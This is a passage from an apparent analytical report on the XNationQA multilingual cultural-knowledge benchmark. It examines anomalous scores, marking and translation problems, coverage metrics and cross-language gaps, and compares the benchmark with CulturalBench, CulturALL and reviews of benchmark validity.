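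Testers can also estimate the margin by bootstrapping. *Lost in Historical Time?* (2026), a study of models on Poland's school-leaving exam in history, uses this method for its 95% intervals. A program draws a new set of questions at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. For XNationQA, the program should draw whole entities, keeping all 28 versions of each question together, because drawing single questions would again count different wordings as separate facts.

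### Scores that look wrong

Three of the models scored as follows in English:

| Model | Monuments (%) | Parks (%) | Wars (%) | Leaders (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96 | 97 | 74 | 62 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 93 | 91 | 77 | 89 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 59 | 64 | 72 | 80 |

GPT-4 was the strongest of the eight models, yet on leaders it scored 27 points below Mixtral and 18 below LLaMA-3-8B, a much smaller model. With 300 leaders, these gaps are far too large to be due to chance. Using one wording instead of four made GPT-4's score a little noisier, but it shouldn't have lowered the score if Tanwar and colleagues picked the wording at random. Errors in the answer key would have lowered Mixtral's score as well, and Mixtral's answers matched the key 89% of the time.

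GPT-4 probably refused some questions or gave answers that the program couldn't read. It may also have received different options from the other models. It is less likely that GPT-4 didn't know the birth years, because over the seven languages it scored 81% on American presidents but 53% on British prime ministers, where LLaMA-3-8B scored 70%.

The quickest way to check a low score is to read the replies. GPT-4 scored 81% on American presidents, so 60 of its 315 answers were marked wrong. Someone with the saved output could sort these in an hour into wrong years, refusals, and right years that the program missed. If nearly all are wrong years, the low score is genuine.

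LLaMA-3-8B scored 89% on monuments in German and 59% in English, a difference of more than 80 monuments. The model is unlikely to know more in German, since only 8% of its training text was set aside for languages other than English. Mistral-7B scored 88% on the English questions and LLaMA-2-13B scored 85%, so the questions weren't faulty. On wars, LLaMA-3-8B did better in English than in German, so its weakness in English is limited to places.

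Some newer models have the same weakness. LLaMA-3.1-8B scored 37% on monuments in English and 78% in Spanish, and Qwen3-8B scored 21% in English and 60% in German. The program may be misreading these models' English answers about places, for example when they describe the site before naming the province. A tester could mark the saved replies by a second rule, then run the questions again with a longer reply limit and an instruction to give only the chosen option. If LLaMA-3-8B's English score rose to nearly 90%, the original result would have come from the marking.

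Aya may also have chosen answers by their position. It scored 11% on both Russian wars and Russian leaders but 40% on Spanish leaders, and these scores changed little between languages. A model that always chose the same position, such as the first option, would produce this pattern if each entity's options stayed in the same order in every language. Rotating the right answer through the four positions, as in the options-only control, would remove the effect.

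### What current models score

There appear to be no published XNationQA scores for any model released in 2026. The newest results are for the Qwen3 models of 2025.

The closest recent evidence is *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026), which tested Claude Opus 5 with English questions about all 54 African countries. The model wrote its own answers instead of choosing from options. It correctly answered 97.7% of 642 politics questions and 95.8% of 689 culture questions. These two categories cover facts such as capitals, leaders and landmarks. The model correctly answered 26.0% of 5,358 questions about official statistics, such as fertility rates.

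Claude Opus 5 also marked the answers, including its own, and no person checked the marking. Even so, most of XNationQA would probably be easy for a model that scores above 95% on African leaders and landmarks without multiple-choice options. The model's overall score was only 40.1%, because statistics made up 80% of the questions. Weighting the three subjects equally would give 73.2%.

Tests on single countries also show high scores on documented facts. In *Lost in Historical Time?*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96.6% on the Polish exam and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.2%. Both did almost as well on Polish history as on world history, while six weaker models did 2.3 to 10.8 points worse. *ChinaHeritaQA* (2026) found that the best models beat people on most types of multiple-choice question about photographs of China's World Heritage Sites.

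Scores are lower for daily life and popular culture. *PUMA* (2026) tests models with images from Poland. Claude Fable 5 got 85% on geography and the environment, 76% on history and culture, and 62% on contemporary life, taking the lower of the two scores the paper reports for each subject. All 30 open models that Mosolova and Seddah tested gave the correct diameter of the golden sphere at Auroville, an experimental town in India, but only four correctly identified what is on the pin that the heroine of *The Hunger Games* wears.

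Rerunning XNationQA on a current model would take 49,280 short prompts. The questions about places would be informative as they are, though the best models might score close to 100%. The questions about years would first need new wrong options, because the spacing of the existing ones gives away the answer.

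## Comparing languages and countries

XNationQA allows comparisons between languages and between countries, but those between languages are much more reliable. A model's Hindi and English scores cover the same 1,760 entities, so a difference between them can't come from the facts tested. Each country has its own facts, so a lower score for Spain than for China may only mean that the questions about Spain are harder.

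### Scores by language

Tanwar and colleagues found that models usually did best in English, which had the highest score in 23 of the 32 combinations of model and topic. Five of the nine exceptions concern leaders, where several models were close to guessing. GPT-4 and Mixtral-8x7B scored as follows:

| Language | GPT-4, parks (%) | GPT-4, wars (%) | Mixtral, parks (%) | Mixtral, wars (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
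| English | 97 | 74 | 91 | 77 |
| German | 95 | 69 | 83 | 74 |
| Spanish | 94 | 69 | 84 | 71 |
| Russian | 90 | 68 | 73 | 66 |
| Hindi | 83 | 58 | 20 | 26 |
| Japanese | 75 | 60 | 31 | 49 |
| Chinese | 60 | 59 | 25 | 48 |

GPT-4 placed 460 of the 473 parks correctly in English and 284 in Chinese, so at least 176 parks that it placed correctly in English were ones it failed to place in Chinese. According to Tanwar and colleagues, models tended to do better in Western languages than in a country's own language, even on questions about that country.

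Tanwar and colleagues count Russian as Western, along with English, German and Spanish, and compare these four languages with Hindi, Japanese and Chinese. This grouping fits some models poorly. On monuments, LLaMA-2-7B scored 36% in Russian, close to its 38% in Japanese and 34% in Chinese, but 76% in Spanish. Bloomz scored 13% in Russian and 44% in Chinese. Tanwar and colleagues state that Bloomz covers all seven languages, but its 46 training languages don't include Russian, German or Japanese.

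The script may matter as much as the region. German and Spanish spell most foreign place names much as English does, so a model that learned "Fujian" from English text will recognise it in a Spanish question. In Russian, Hindi, Japanese and Chinese, the model must have learned another written form. Scores in Russian often fall between those in the Latin-script languages and those in Hindi, Japanese and Chinese, as they do for both models in the table.

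### Scores by country

Tanwar and colleagues point out that models often scored higher on China, India and Japan than on Germany or Spain, so the gap between Western and non-Western languages doesn't hold for countries. The table below averages their results over all seven languages. The first column of scores counts every entity equally, and the others count each of the four topics equally.

| Country | GPT-4, by entity (%) | GPT-4, by topic (%) | Mixtral, by topic (%) | LLaMA-3-8B, by topic (%) |
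|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 86 | 87 | 65 | 71 |
| China | 83 | 82 | 62 | 65 |
| United Kingdom | 76 | 80 | 67 | 70 |
| India | 83 | 78 | 62 | 68 |
| Japan | 71 | 77 | 62 | 63 |
| Spain | 63 | 73 | 59 | 57 |
| Germany | 73 | 71 | 59 | 58 |
| Mexico | 65 | 68 | 52 | 51 |
| Russia | 56 | 62 | 55 | 56 |

GPT-4 scored about 20 points higher on India than on Spain when every entity counts equally, but only 5 points higher when every topic counts equally. Most of the gap comes from Spain's 255 wars, many of them obscure. Japan scores lower than Germany when entities count equally and higher when topics do. All three models score higher on the three Asian countries than on Germany and Spain even when topics count equally, so the weighting alone doesn't explain the finding. The lists still could, since nobody has shown that the 11 Chinese wars and 29 German ones are equally hard.

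Russia's low score may also be misleading. GPT-4 scored only 31% on Russian wars, while Mixtral scored 56%, even though GPT-4 was the stronger model overall. As with the leaders, refusals or unreadable replies could explain this better than a lack of knowledge.

Tanwar and colleagues conclude that a model can know a nation well without being able to express that knowledge in the nation's language. The scores are consistent with this, but they don't show whether a language is relatively better for its own country. A comparison of four scores would:

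home advantage = (Chinese − English, on facts about China) − (Chinese − English, on all other facts)

The second bracket measures how much a model's performance drops in general when it works in Chinese. If the result is positive, Chinese is especially useful for Chinese facts, even if the model still does better in English. The difficulty of the lists largely cancels out because each bracket compares the same facts in two languages.

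### Total coverage and smooth coverage

An average can hide which facts a model gets right in each language. Two languages with scores of 60% could share all of their correct answers or only a third of them. To measure the overlap, Tanwar and colleagues introduced two scores. They treat an entity as covered in a language if the model answers at least three of its four wordings correctly. If C₁ to C₇ are the sets of entities covered in each of the seven languages,

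total coverage = |C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ … ∩ C₇| / |C₁ ∪ C₂ ∪ … ∪ C₇|

The score is the number of entities that the model covers in all seven languages divided by the number that it covers in at least one. A model that covers the same entities in every language scores 1.

Smooth coverage gives credit for partial success. For entity *e* in language *l*, let *m*(*e*, *l*) be the share of the four wordings that the model answers correctly. Then, for *N* entities,

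smooth coverage = (1/*N*) × sum over entities of [lowest *m*(*e*, *l*) / (highest *m*(*e*, *l*) + ε)]

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. An entity with three correct wordings in the worst language and four in the best contributes 0.75.

| Topic | GPT-4, total (%) | GPT-4, smooth (%) | Mixtral, total (%) | Mixtral, smooth (%) | Mixtral, total, Western languages only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
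| Monuments | 63 | 62 | 2 | 5 | 72 |
| Parks | 44 | 44 | 1 | 2 | 60 |
| Wars | 47 | 40 | 9 | 13 | 59 |
| Leaders | 28 | 24 | 2 | 4 | 73 |

Mixtral's knowledge seems to transfer well among the four Western languages but hardly at all to other languages. Comparing only four languages raises total coverage anyway, because there are fewer chances to fail, but not nearly enough to explain the rise from 2% to 72%.

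Guessing also lowers total coverage. Suppose a model knows half of the facts in all seven languages and guesses the rest, with a 25% chance of success each time. Its knowledge transfers perfectly. With one question per fact in each language:

- right in every language: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25⁷ ≈ 0.50
- right in at least one language: 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.75⁷) ≈ 0.93
- total coverage: 0.50 / 0.93 ≈ 0.54

Lucky guesses increase the fraction's denominator but almost never its numerator. A model that knows nothing gets 87% of facts right at least once in seven tries by guessing.

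The three-of-four rule removes most of this luck. The chance of guessing at least three of four wordings correctly is 13/256, or about 5%. Over seven languages, the model would pass by guessing in at least one language on about 31% of the facts it doesn't know. The denominator is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.31 ≈ 0.65 and total coverage is about 0.77, so a model that transfers its knowledge perfectly still loses almost a quarter of the score.

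GPT-4 got only one question per entity in each language, so the three-of-four rule could not apply to it. Its coverage is not comparable with the other models' coverage, and guessing could lower it more. The wording could also vary between languages, so GPT-4 may have had to say in English when a war began and in Chinese when it "took place".

With a single question, *m* is always 0 or 1, and smooth coverage is the share of all entities that the model gets right in every language. GPT-4's scores can therefore be converted back into counts. Of the 300 leaders, it got 72 right in all seven languages and 253 right in at least one. It got the other 47 wrong in every language, more than the roughly 40 expected from random guessing. Since GPT-4 clearly knew many of the answers, it must have repeated the same failure across languages, either by choosing the same wrong year or by refusing each time.

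A different weakness of smooth coverage is that it mixes how much a model knows with how consistently it knows it across languages, because facts the model never gets right count as zero. For example, a model that knows half of the facts in every language and refuses to answer about the rest gets a total coverage of 1 but a smooth coverage of 0.5.

Both scores can also be high for a model that knows nothing. A model that always picks the first option gets a total coverage of 100% if the options are in the same order in every language. Aya, which may have chosen by position, had the second-highest total coverage on leaders (17%) despite scoring below chance.

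A simpler measure avoids most of these problems. Take only the entities that a model gets right in all four English wordings, find the share *s* that it also gets right in another language, and correct for guessing:

transfer = (*s* − 0.25) / 0.75

The half-knowing model in the example scores over 0.99, as it should. The measure still requires shuffled answer options, and because it starts from English, it misses anything a model knows only in Chinese.

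### Why a model does worse in another language

Four explanations compete for any gap between two languages:

- **Missing knowledge.** The model never learned the fact, or learned it in a way that it can use only in some languages.
- **Poor comprehension.** The model doesn't understand the question well enough to answer it.
- **Unrecognised names.** The question is clear, but the translation of the park or leader's name is wrong or unfamiliar.
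- **Marking.** The model answers correctly and the program fails to read the answer.

Marking and translation alone can produce a large gap between languages. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) examines MGSM, a set of 250 school maths problems that professionals translated from English into ten other languages. GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French. The marking program used English punctuation rules, so it read the French "2.000" (two thousand) as 2. A better rule for finding the number raised the French score to 90.0%.

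The Google researchers then repaired the questions. One German version asked how many girls were in the Scouts, while the English version asked how many were not. The corrections raised GPT-5's French score to 98.4% and its English score to 99.6%, narrowing the gap from 17.6 points to 1.2, or three questions. Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, improved even more in Bengali. It often answered in Bengali numerals, which the scoring program couldn't match, and the new marking rule alone raised its score from 45.2% to 86.4%.

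Peter and colleagues looked for bad translations mainly among the questions that most strong models had failed, and revised those until the models could solve them, which favours a small gap between languages. Some weaker models still had large gaps afterwards. GPT OSS 20B, an open OpenAI model, scored 99.6% in English and 81.2% in Swahili. The researchers warn against concluding that language gaps have disappeared in general, since the strongest models now solve nearly everything in this test. Maths problems also contain the information needed to solve them, whereas a question about a park requires the model to recall facts.

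Their lesson about marking does apply to XNationQA. LLaMA-2-7B scored 3.8% on monuments in Hindi, and Mistral-7B scored 13.9% on parks in Japanese. Scores that far below 25% suggest that many correct replies were marked wrong. One possible cause is that the models answered in English. In a different experiment, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (*MAKIEVAL*, 2025) found that Mistral-7B frequently replied in English whatever the language of the request, and that a Qwen model replied in Chinese up to 80% of the time. If XNationQA's program looked for the translated option, the English answer "Fujian" would earn a point in Spanish, where the spelling is the same, but not in Hindi. This would look like a gap between Western and non-Western languages.

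This can't be the whole explanation. Years are usually written the same way in English and Japanese, yet Mixtral's score on leaders fell from 89% in English to 33% in Japanese.

Names probably explain part of that fall. Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, took questions from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one language and compared answers in that language with answers in others. When they changed only the names in the translated questions back to the original language, two Google models recovered 60–70% of what they had lost. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) also found that, across 17 languages, models that translated names well gave more consistent answers.

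Piratla and colleagues argue that most of the remaining disagreement between languages comes from uncertainty. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash when Kreeda Bharti, an Indian sports organisation, was founded. It correctly answered 1992 in Hindi, and its answers in other languages scattered around that year. A model that couldn't connect the question with the organisation would have guessed years from anywhere in history. When they took ten answers per question and used the most common one, the languages agreed much more often, and they estimate that scatter accounts for 90–95% of the cases they examined. This finding applies only to languages that a model has seen plenty of in training.

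An uncertainty of a few years matters a great deal in XNationQA, because the wrong years are only five to ten years from the correct one. This uncertainty also lowers total coverage. A model that answers every question correctly 90% of the time, independently in each language, is right in all seven languages only 0.9⁷ ≈ 48% of the time.

Other researchers have looked inside models to find the step at which factual answers go wrong. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) describes a process in which a model retrieves a fact through English-centred mechanisms and then translates it into the language of the question. In the experiments of *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025), models often found the right answer but failed in the final step of expressing it. Multiple-choice options should make that step easier, because they already include the right answer in the right language.

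Sources in two languages sometimes disagree. In *Where's Waldo?*, Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 12,000 questions from facts that one language edition of Wikipedia lacks or on which two editions conflict. When only one edition had the fact, the eight models generally used it, whatever the language of the question. When the editions conflicted, the models strongly preferred the account in the language of the question. The same may happen with facts that models recall, such as when the war between China and Japan began, so different answers in two languages don't always mean that a model has failed to recall a fact.

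### Missing facts or weak language skills

Missing knowledge is the main problem on locally written tests, at least for strong models. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) classified by hand every mistake that a large Qwen3 reasoning model made in 11 languages on INCLUDE, the collection of local exam questions. Most mistakes were factual, meaning the model interpreted the question correctly but had the wrong information. In Bengali and Chinese, more than 96% were factual. The models they studied also reasoned almost entirely in English, whatever the language of the question.

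INCLUDE doesn't settle the cause of XNationQA's language gaps. It asks different questions in each language, so a model can miss a Bengali question because it never learned the fact. But when GPT-4 places a park correctly in English and wrongly in Chinese, it has learned the fact. A model that doesn't recognise a name may also reason sensibly about the wrong place, which a person reading its reasoning could easily label a factual error.

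Skorobogat and colleagues also found that scores on INCLUDE rose and fell with scores on MMLU-Pro, an English test (a correlation of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement), but not with the ratings users gave the models in several languages (−0.26). They compared only three models, each with and without step-by-step reasoning, which is too few to distinguish the second figure from zero. Still, a model can apparently improve on such a test by learning more facts without getting better at the languages.

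Their alternative requires almost no factual recall. A model translates an English passage through four languages and back into English, and a second model judges how much of the meaning survived. Gemini 3 Flash produced acceptable results for 97% of passages on routes through widely used languages, such as Japanese, Korean, Chinese and Russian, but for only 59% on routes that included languages such as Amharic or Quechua. The large Qwen3 reasoning model fell from 80% to 1%. A poor result doesn't show which of the four languages caused the problem, but a model that can't translate a paragraph into Hindi and back will probably struggle with XNationQA in Hindi too.

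### Is English always best?

Results from other tests differ on how much English helps, partly because researchers build the English and local versions in different ways. For *Macaron*, Elsetohy, Hadhoud and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 templates and had native speakers from 20 countries fill them with local content. Each person wrote a question in English and then translated it into their own language, so someone who knew the names checked both versions. Three other native speakers then answered every translated question, and all three agreed on about 91% of them.

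On the multiple-choice questions, the three reasoning models from commercial companies scored 82.4% in English and 81.1% in the local languages. Open models scored 6.8 points lower in the local languages on average, and Llama 3.1-8B scored 10.8 points lower. The largest gaps were in languages such as Amharic, Yoruba and Zulu, which XNationQA doesn't include.

The near parity of the reasoning models is based on three versions of Google's Gemini, whose gaps ranged from −4.2 to +0.8 points. DeepSeek v3.1, which lost 5.6 points without step-by-step reasoning and 0.6 with it, is a better comparison. Reasoning may give a model time to work out what a name or phrase means. However, Elsetohy and colleagues may have marked the two versions by different methods, which could explain some of the difference.

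Zhao and colleagues told seven models to write about 50 words on, for example, a person from Japan having dinner, in 13 languages. A program then matched the dishes, books and clothes in the texts to Wikidata and recorded where they came from. Naming the country increased the share of items from that country most when the request was in English, which the researchers take as a sign that English activates cultural knowledge best.

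That conclusion depends on measuring the increase, because requests in a local language already produced some local items even when they didn't name a country. Once the country was named, the share of Japanese items for Llama 3 rose from 9% to 22% with Japanese requests and from 0% to 22% with English ones. The final share was higher with English requests for India (17% against 13% in Hindi) and lower for Turkey (13% against 18% in Turkish). Texts in a country's own language also mentioned slightly more distinct items on average, about 27 against 24. There are many good answers to what a Japanese person might eat, so leaving out sushi isn't a mistake in the way that naming the wrong province is.

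The newest study, *INCLUDE-2.0*, found the opposite of XNationQA's result for strong models. Each question appears in its original language and in an English translation by GPT-5.5. On questions about particular places, all four commercial models did better in the original language, by 4.3 to 9.7 points, while eighteen of the twenty open models did better in English.

The translation itself may favour the original language, just as XNationQA's translations favour English. Questions with the same answer everywhere, such as those in maths, provide a check, because local knowledge can't help with them. The table gives each model's score in the original language minus its score in English, in points:

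| Model | Same answer everywhere | Widely documented local facts | Facts found mainly in local sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +5.6 | +4.7 | +11.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | +2.7 | +3.6 | +9.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −1.1 | −1.0 | +6.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +1.0 | +1.1 | +6.2 |
| Qwen 3-8B (open) | −9.6 | −8.1 | −3.2 |

Gemini's 5.6-point advantage on questions like maths probably comes mostly from flaws in the English translations. Subtracting the first column from the others leaves the four commercial models within one point of zero on widely documented facts, but 5 to 8 points remain for facts found mainly in local sources. XNationQA covers widely documented facts, so this agrees with Tanwar and colleagues' finding that a country's own language has no special advantage for such facts. The local language does seem to help with less documented knowledge, though translation errors may explain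 part of the gap, since the name of a village festival is more likely to be mistranslated than a term in physics.

Across the models, 13.6% of the questions about particular places drew answers no better than chance in both languages. Among countries with many questions, Ghana and Nigeria had the highest shares of such questions. The models probably never learned the answers, so changing the language or the marking rule would not recover them.

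### Separating the explanations

A tester can check the explanations one by one, starting with the easiest to check. For GPT-4 on park questions in Chinese, the gap to explain is 37 points.

1. Mark the saved replies again, accepting the right answer in English or Chinese. Then rerun the questions with numbered options and ask for the number alone, which looks the same in both languages. Any rise in the Chinese score was due to marking.
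2. Ask control questions in the same format that need no knowledge of the country, such as which of four years comes first. A model that fails these in Chinese but not in English has trouble with the language or the instructions.
3. Replace the translated name of each park with the English one and leave the rest of the question in Chinese. If the score rises from 60% to 85%, names account for about 25 of the 37 points.
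4. Ask each question ten times, with the options in a different order each time, and take the most common answer. A further rise shows that the model had the fact but was unsure of it.
5. Sort the remaining entities into four groups: right in both languages, right only in English, right only in Chinese, and wrong in both. Facts that are wrong in both are probably missing. Facts that stay right in only one language are the best evidence that the model's knowledge doesn't transfer.

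The tester should run the same steps in English, since better marking or repeated answers may raise the English score as well. The order of the steps also affects the result. Steps 3 and 4 may correct some of the same answers, because a familiar name makes a model more certain, and the gain is then counted under whichever step comes first. Running each step alone as well as in sequence shows how much they overlap.

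## Checking the score against people and other tests

Evidence can support a benchmark score only for a stated use. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) takes this principle from the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who wrote in 1955, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." A tester can check the claim that a model is culturally literate against the people whose shared knowledge the test should cover, other tasks that a culturally literate model should do well, and the usual standards for building tests.

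### What citizens know

Tanwar and colleagues report no human scores, and the six students who checked the translations didn't answer the questions. So XNationQA's results don't show whether most Germans could pick Olaf Scholz's birth year from four options, or whether most Spaniards could date a tenth of the 255 wars on Spain's list.

Surveys give some reason for doubt. In 2018 the Woodrow Wilson National Fellowship Foundation, an American education charity, gave 1,000 Americans multiple-choice questions like those in the US citizenship test. Only 36% reached the pass mark of six out of ten. Only 13% knew the year in which the states ratified the Constitution, fewer than would get it right by guessing among four options. Most chose 1776, so they evidently recognized the date but attached the wrong event to it. The pass rate was 74% among people over 65 and 19% among those under 45.

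Survey respondents have little reason to try hard, so these figures may understate what they know. But the figures fit the older results that alarmed Hirsch, in which most 17-year-olds could not place the Civil War in the right half-century. If citizens are this unsure of dates, a model that gets 90% of a country's dates right knows far more than they do, and its score reflects what it has read more than membership of a community. Similarly, about nine in ten applicants for American citizenship pass the official test, but they study a published list of questions first.

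Researchers could check the score directly by giving XNationQA's questions to people in the nine countries. If 200 adults in each country, 1,800 in total, answered 50 questions about their own country and 50 about one of the others, the share who got any one question right would have a margin of error of at most 7 percentage points. If 85% answered a question correctly, the correction for guessing would put the share who knew the answer at about 80%.

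The design copies the wedding-letters experiment. If Germans beat Mexicans on German facts and lose to them on Mexican facts, the questions measure national knowledge. The share of people who know each fact also matters. If 30% of Germans and 2% of Mexicans know a fact, it is German knowledge, but a German newspaper can't assume its readers know it.

### CulturalBench

Chiu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) built this kind of check into their test. CulturalBench covers 45 countries and regions and 17 topics, from food to the etiquette of greetings. Its first version had 1,227 questions and the current one has 1,696. People wrote the questions, and five others checked each one, keeping it only if at least four of them agreed on the answer.

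The test has an easy and a hard version. The easy version is multiple choice with four options, and a guessing shortcut scores about 40% on it. The hard version asks separately whether each option is true, and the model gets the point only if it judges all four correctly. Random guessing would score (1/2)⁴, or about 6%.

People scored 92.4%. On the hard version, 2024 models ranged from 28.7% for Aya-8B, a small open model, to about 61% for OpenAI's o1. Models did badly on questions with several right answers, such as which utensils people in China usually eat with, because they tended to settle on one.

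The 31-point gap between people and o1 is evidence that locals knew things the models didn't, but three features of the design widen it.

- The rule for keeping questions guarantees a high human score. If the 92.4% is the average of the same five people's answers, it could not have fallen below 80%, and it means that all five agreed on about 62% of the questions.
- The writers worked with methods from red-teaming, in which people look for inputs that make a model fail. This favours questions that are easy for locals and hard for models.
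- Needing four correct judgements in a row magnifies small weaknesses. If the four judgements were independent, o1's 61% would correspond to getting each one right 88% of the time, and Aya's 28.7% to 73%.

These scores are also two years old, and the best models have probably closed some of the distance since.

The rule of four in five could improve XNationQA by removing facts that only specialists know, but five people are too few to apply it reliably. If half of a country knows a fact and everyone else guesses among four options, each person has a 62.5% chance of being right, and the fact will pass 38% of the time. A fact that 20% of people know would still pass 9% of the time. With 50 people and the same 80% threshold, hardly any facts of either kind would pass.

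### CulturALL and everyday situations

Even if a country's citizens did know the facts in XNationQA, a model that recalls them might not be more useful to people there. The most direct way to find out is to test models on the kinds of requests people make.

*CulturALL* (Lin, Lyu and colleagues, April 2026) is such a test. It has 2,610 situations in 14 languages, covering 51 countries and regions and 16 topics. Each item describes a situation and asks a question with a short, checkable answer. The writers avoided naming the culture, so the model has to infer it from the language, the institutions and other clues. In one Chinese example about choosing flowers in late August, the model must work out which festival is near, know its customs, recall what different flowers stand for, and use all this to suggest flowers.

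Annotators based some of the situations on their own lives and adapted others from situations in another language. For example, a question about a visa for Hong Kong led to one about a French employee's permit to work in Belgium. GPT-4o rewrote items from older cultural tests as situations and drafted more from 3,518 pages the team collected, mostly posts on the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu.

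Three models then attempted every draft. If two or more got it right, an annotator tried to make it harder, for example by replacing Hong Kong with the MacLehose Trail, a hiking route there, or by merging two questions into one. In the final review, annotators accepted 75.0% of the items, revised 8.1% and rejected 16.9%. The team also dropped every item that all 15 tested configurations solved, where a configuration is a model with a particular setting for reasoning and web search.

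The table gives the percentage correct for some of them. Easy items were solved by 10 to 14 configurations, and hard items by at most four.

| Model | Web search | All items | Easy (470) | Hard (1,440) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 44.5 | 92.6 | 18.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 37.9 | 90.9 | 10.1 |
| GPT-5 | No | 37.6 | 91.3 | 10.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | No | 36.7 | 91.5 | 9.4 |
| Qwen3-235B (open) | No | 23.7 | 67.2 | 4.7 |

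Lin and colleagues selected the items for difficulty, partly using the same models they score, so the best score of 44.5% doesn't mean that the model fails at more than half of everyday requests. They also compare the models only with one another, so we can't tell how many of these situations a local person would get right. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

Web search added 6.6 points to Gemini 2.5 Pro's score. If missing facts were the main obstacle, search should have helped more, which suggests that much of the difficulty lies in working out what the situation calls for. This inference is loose, because a model may also search badly. The two Qwen models gained nothing from search or did slightly worse.

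When the researchers translated CulturALL's items into English, the score of Gemini 2.5 Pro with search fell from 44.5% to 36.4%. But models tested on XNationQA usually did best in English. Part of the difference is probably that XNationQA names the country in every question, while translating a CulturALL item removes the clue its original language gives. Search in the local language may also find better pages.

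CulturALL has weaknesses as a measure of how well models serve local users. It covers 51 countries and regions, but its 15 annotators represented only ten nationalities. The annotators for English, Spanish, Japanese and Korean were Chinese speakers who had studied the language for eight to twenty years. The team searched Xiaohongshu in Chinese even for items about other countries, so some items may reflect what Chinese visitors ask about a place more than what its residents need. A check of 100 finished items found no faults, but it used the team's own criteria.

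### Does recalling facts predict doing well?

A researcher could give the same models both tests to see whether those that recall more national facts also handle more situations correctly. Neither Tanwar and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues did this, and they tested no models in common.

The closest evidence comes from tests of both factual knowledge and its use. *Nunchi-Bench* (2025) tested models on Korean superstitions and found that they generally recognised the facts but struggled to apply them in practical situations. Stating the cultural setting helped more than asking in Korean. Similarly, in the earlier example of the French shopper, models could name the shopper's country but still answered in Fahrenheit. Recall seems necessary for much culturally appropriate help, but these results show that it isn't sufficient. They don't show whether models that recall more facts also apply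 them better.

Even a strong correlation could mislead, because strong models tend to do well on everything. XNationQA's own results illustrate the problem. A common measure of agreement between two rankings is Spearman's correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *d* is the difference between a model's ranks on the two tests and *n* is the number of models. For Tanwar and colleagues' eight models, the squared differences between the monument and leader ranks add up to 16, so ρ = 1 − 96/504 ≈ 0.81. This is weak evidence that the two tests measure one thing, cultural literacy, because the 95% interval for eight models runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.97, and a test of algebra might rank the models in much the same order.

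*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 53 models ranked on 56 benchmarks, each labelled with the concept it was supposed to measure. Two tests of the same concept should agree more closely than two tests of different concepts, but for abilities such as knowledge and reasoning, they often didn't. In some cases, tests that shared a format, such as multiple choice, agreed more closely than tests that shared a concept. One score from BBQ, a well-known test of social bias, ranked models more like the reasoning tests did than like other bias tests did.

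They also worked with single questions, using a formula from educational testing:

P(model *m* answers question *i* correctly) = σ(θₘ − *b*ᵢ)

θₘ is the model's ability, *b*ᵢ is the question's difficulty, and σ turns the difference into a probability. For each pair of benchmarks, the researchers hid a fifth of the answers and fitted the formula to the rest in two ways. One gave each model a single ability for both tests, and the other gave it a separate ability for each. If the second version predicts the hidden answers no better, one ability describes both tests equally well. The formula assumes that each test measures a single thing, which isn't true of every benchmark. Applied to XNationQA, it could show whether placing monuments and dating leaders draw on the same ability, though eight models would be far too few.

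A study comparing knowledge of national facts with everyday help therefore needs a third test unrelated to culture, such as maths. The researcher can then check, as Thellmann and colleagues did for translated tests, whether the national facts score predicts the situations score better than the maths score alone does. The study should also include a free-answer version of XNationQA, so that any agreement between the scores can't come from a shared multiple-choice format.

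### How XNationQA compares with other benchmarks

Few benchmarks go through such checks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks at six leading conferences, nearly all of them between 2020 and 2024. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 articles to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini and then 29 experts decided which of those to include. The experts recorded how each article defined what it was measuring, chose its questions, scored the answers and justified its claims. Almost every article was weak in at least one of these areas.

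Of the 445 articles, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested or unclear. Only about 41% of all the articles therefore had a widely agreed definition. Tanwar and colleagues followed Hirsch in defining cultural literacy, but the term is contested, and critics object both to Hirsch's list and to tests that reduce culture to trivia.

A benchmark's questions are a sample of those its designers could have asked. In 12.3% of the articles, the designers used only material that was readily available, and in another 27.0% they did so in part. Only 17.1% drew any of their questions at random from a defined set. XNationQA's lists of parks and monuments follow explicit rules, which is better than taking whatever is available, but its lists of wars depend on what Wikipedia's editors had compiled.

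Only 16.0% of the articles used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing scores. Tanwar and colleagues tested the gap between Western and non-Western languages and found it statistically significant. But they report no margins of error for individual countries, where such margins matter most because some of the lists are so short.

Comparisons with people appeared in 32.4% of the articles, and comparisons with other tests of the same thing in 35.2%. XNationQA has neither, but it follows two of Bean and colleagues' recommendations well by reporting its four topics separately and asking each question in several wordings.

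The reviewers' coding was moderately reliable. Two experts independently coded 46 of the articles, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Whether a definition is contested is a matter of opinion, so the broad pattern is more reliable than any single percentage. The review describes the field's usual practice, but that doesn't excuse a particular benchmark for following it.

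### Starting from the claim

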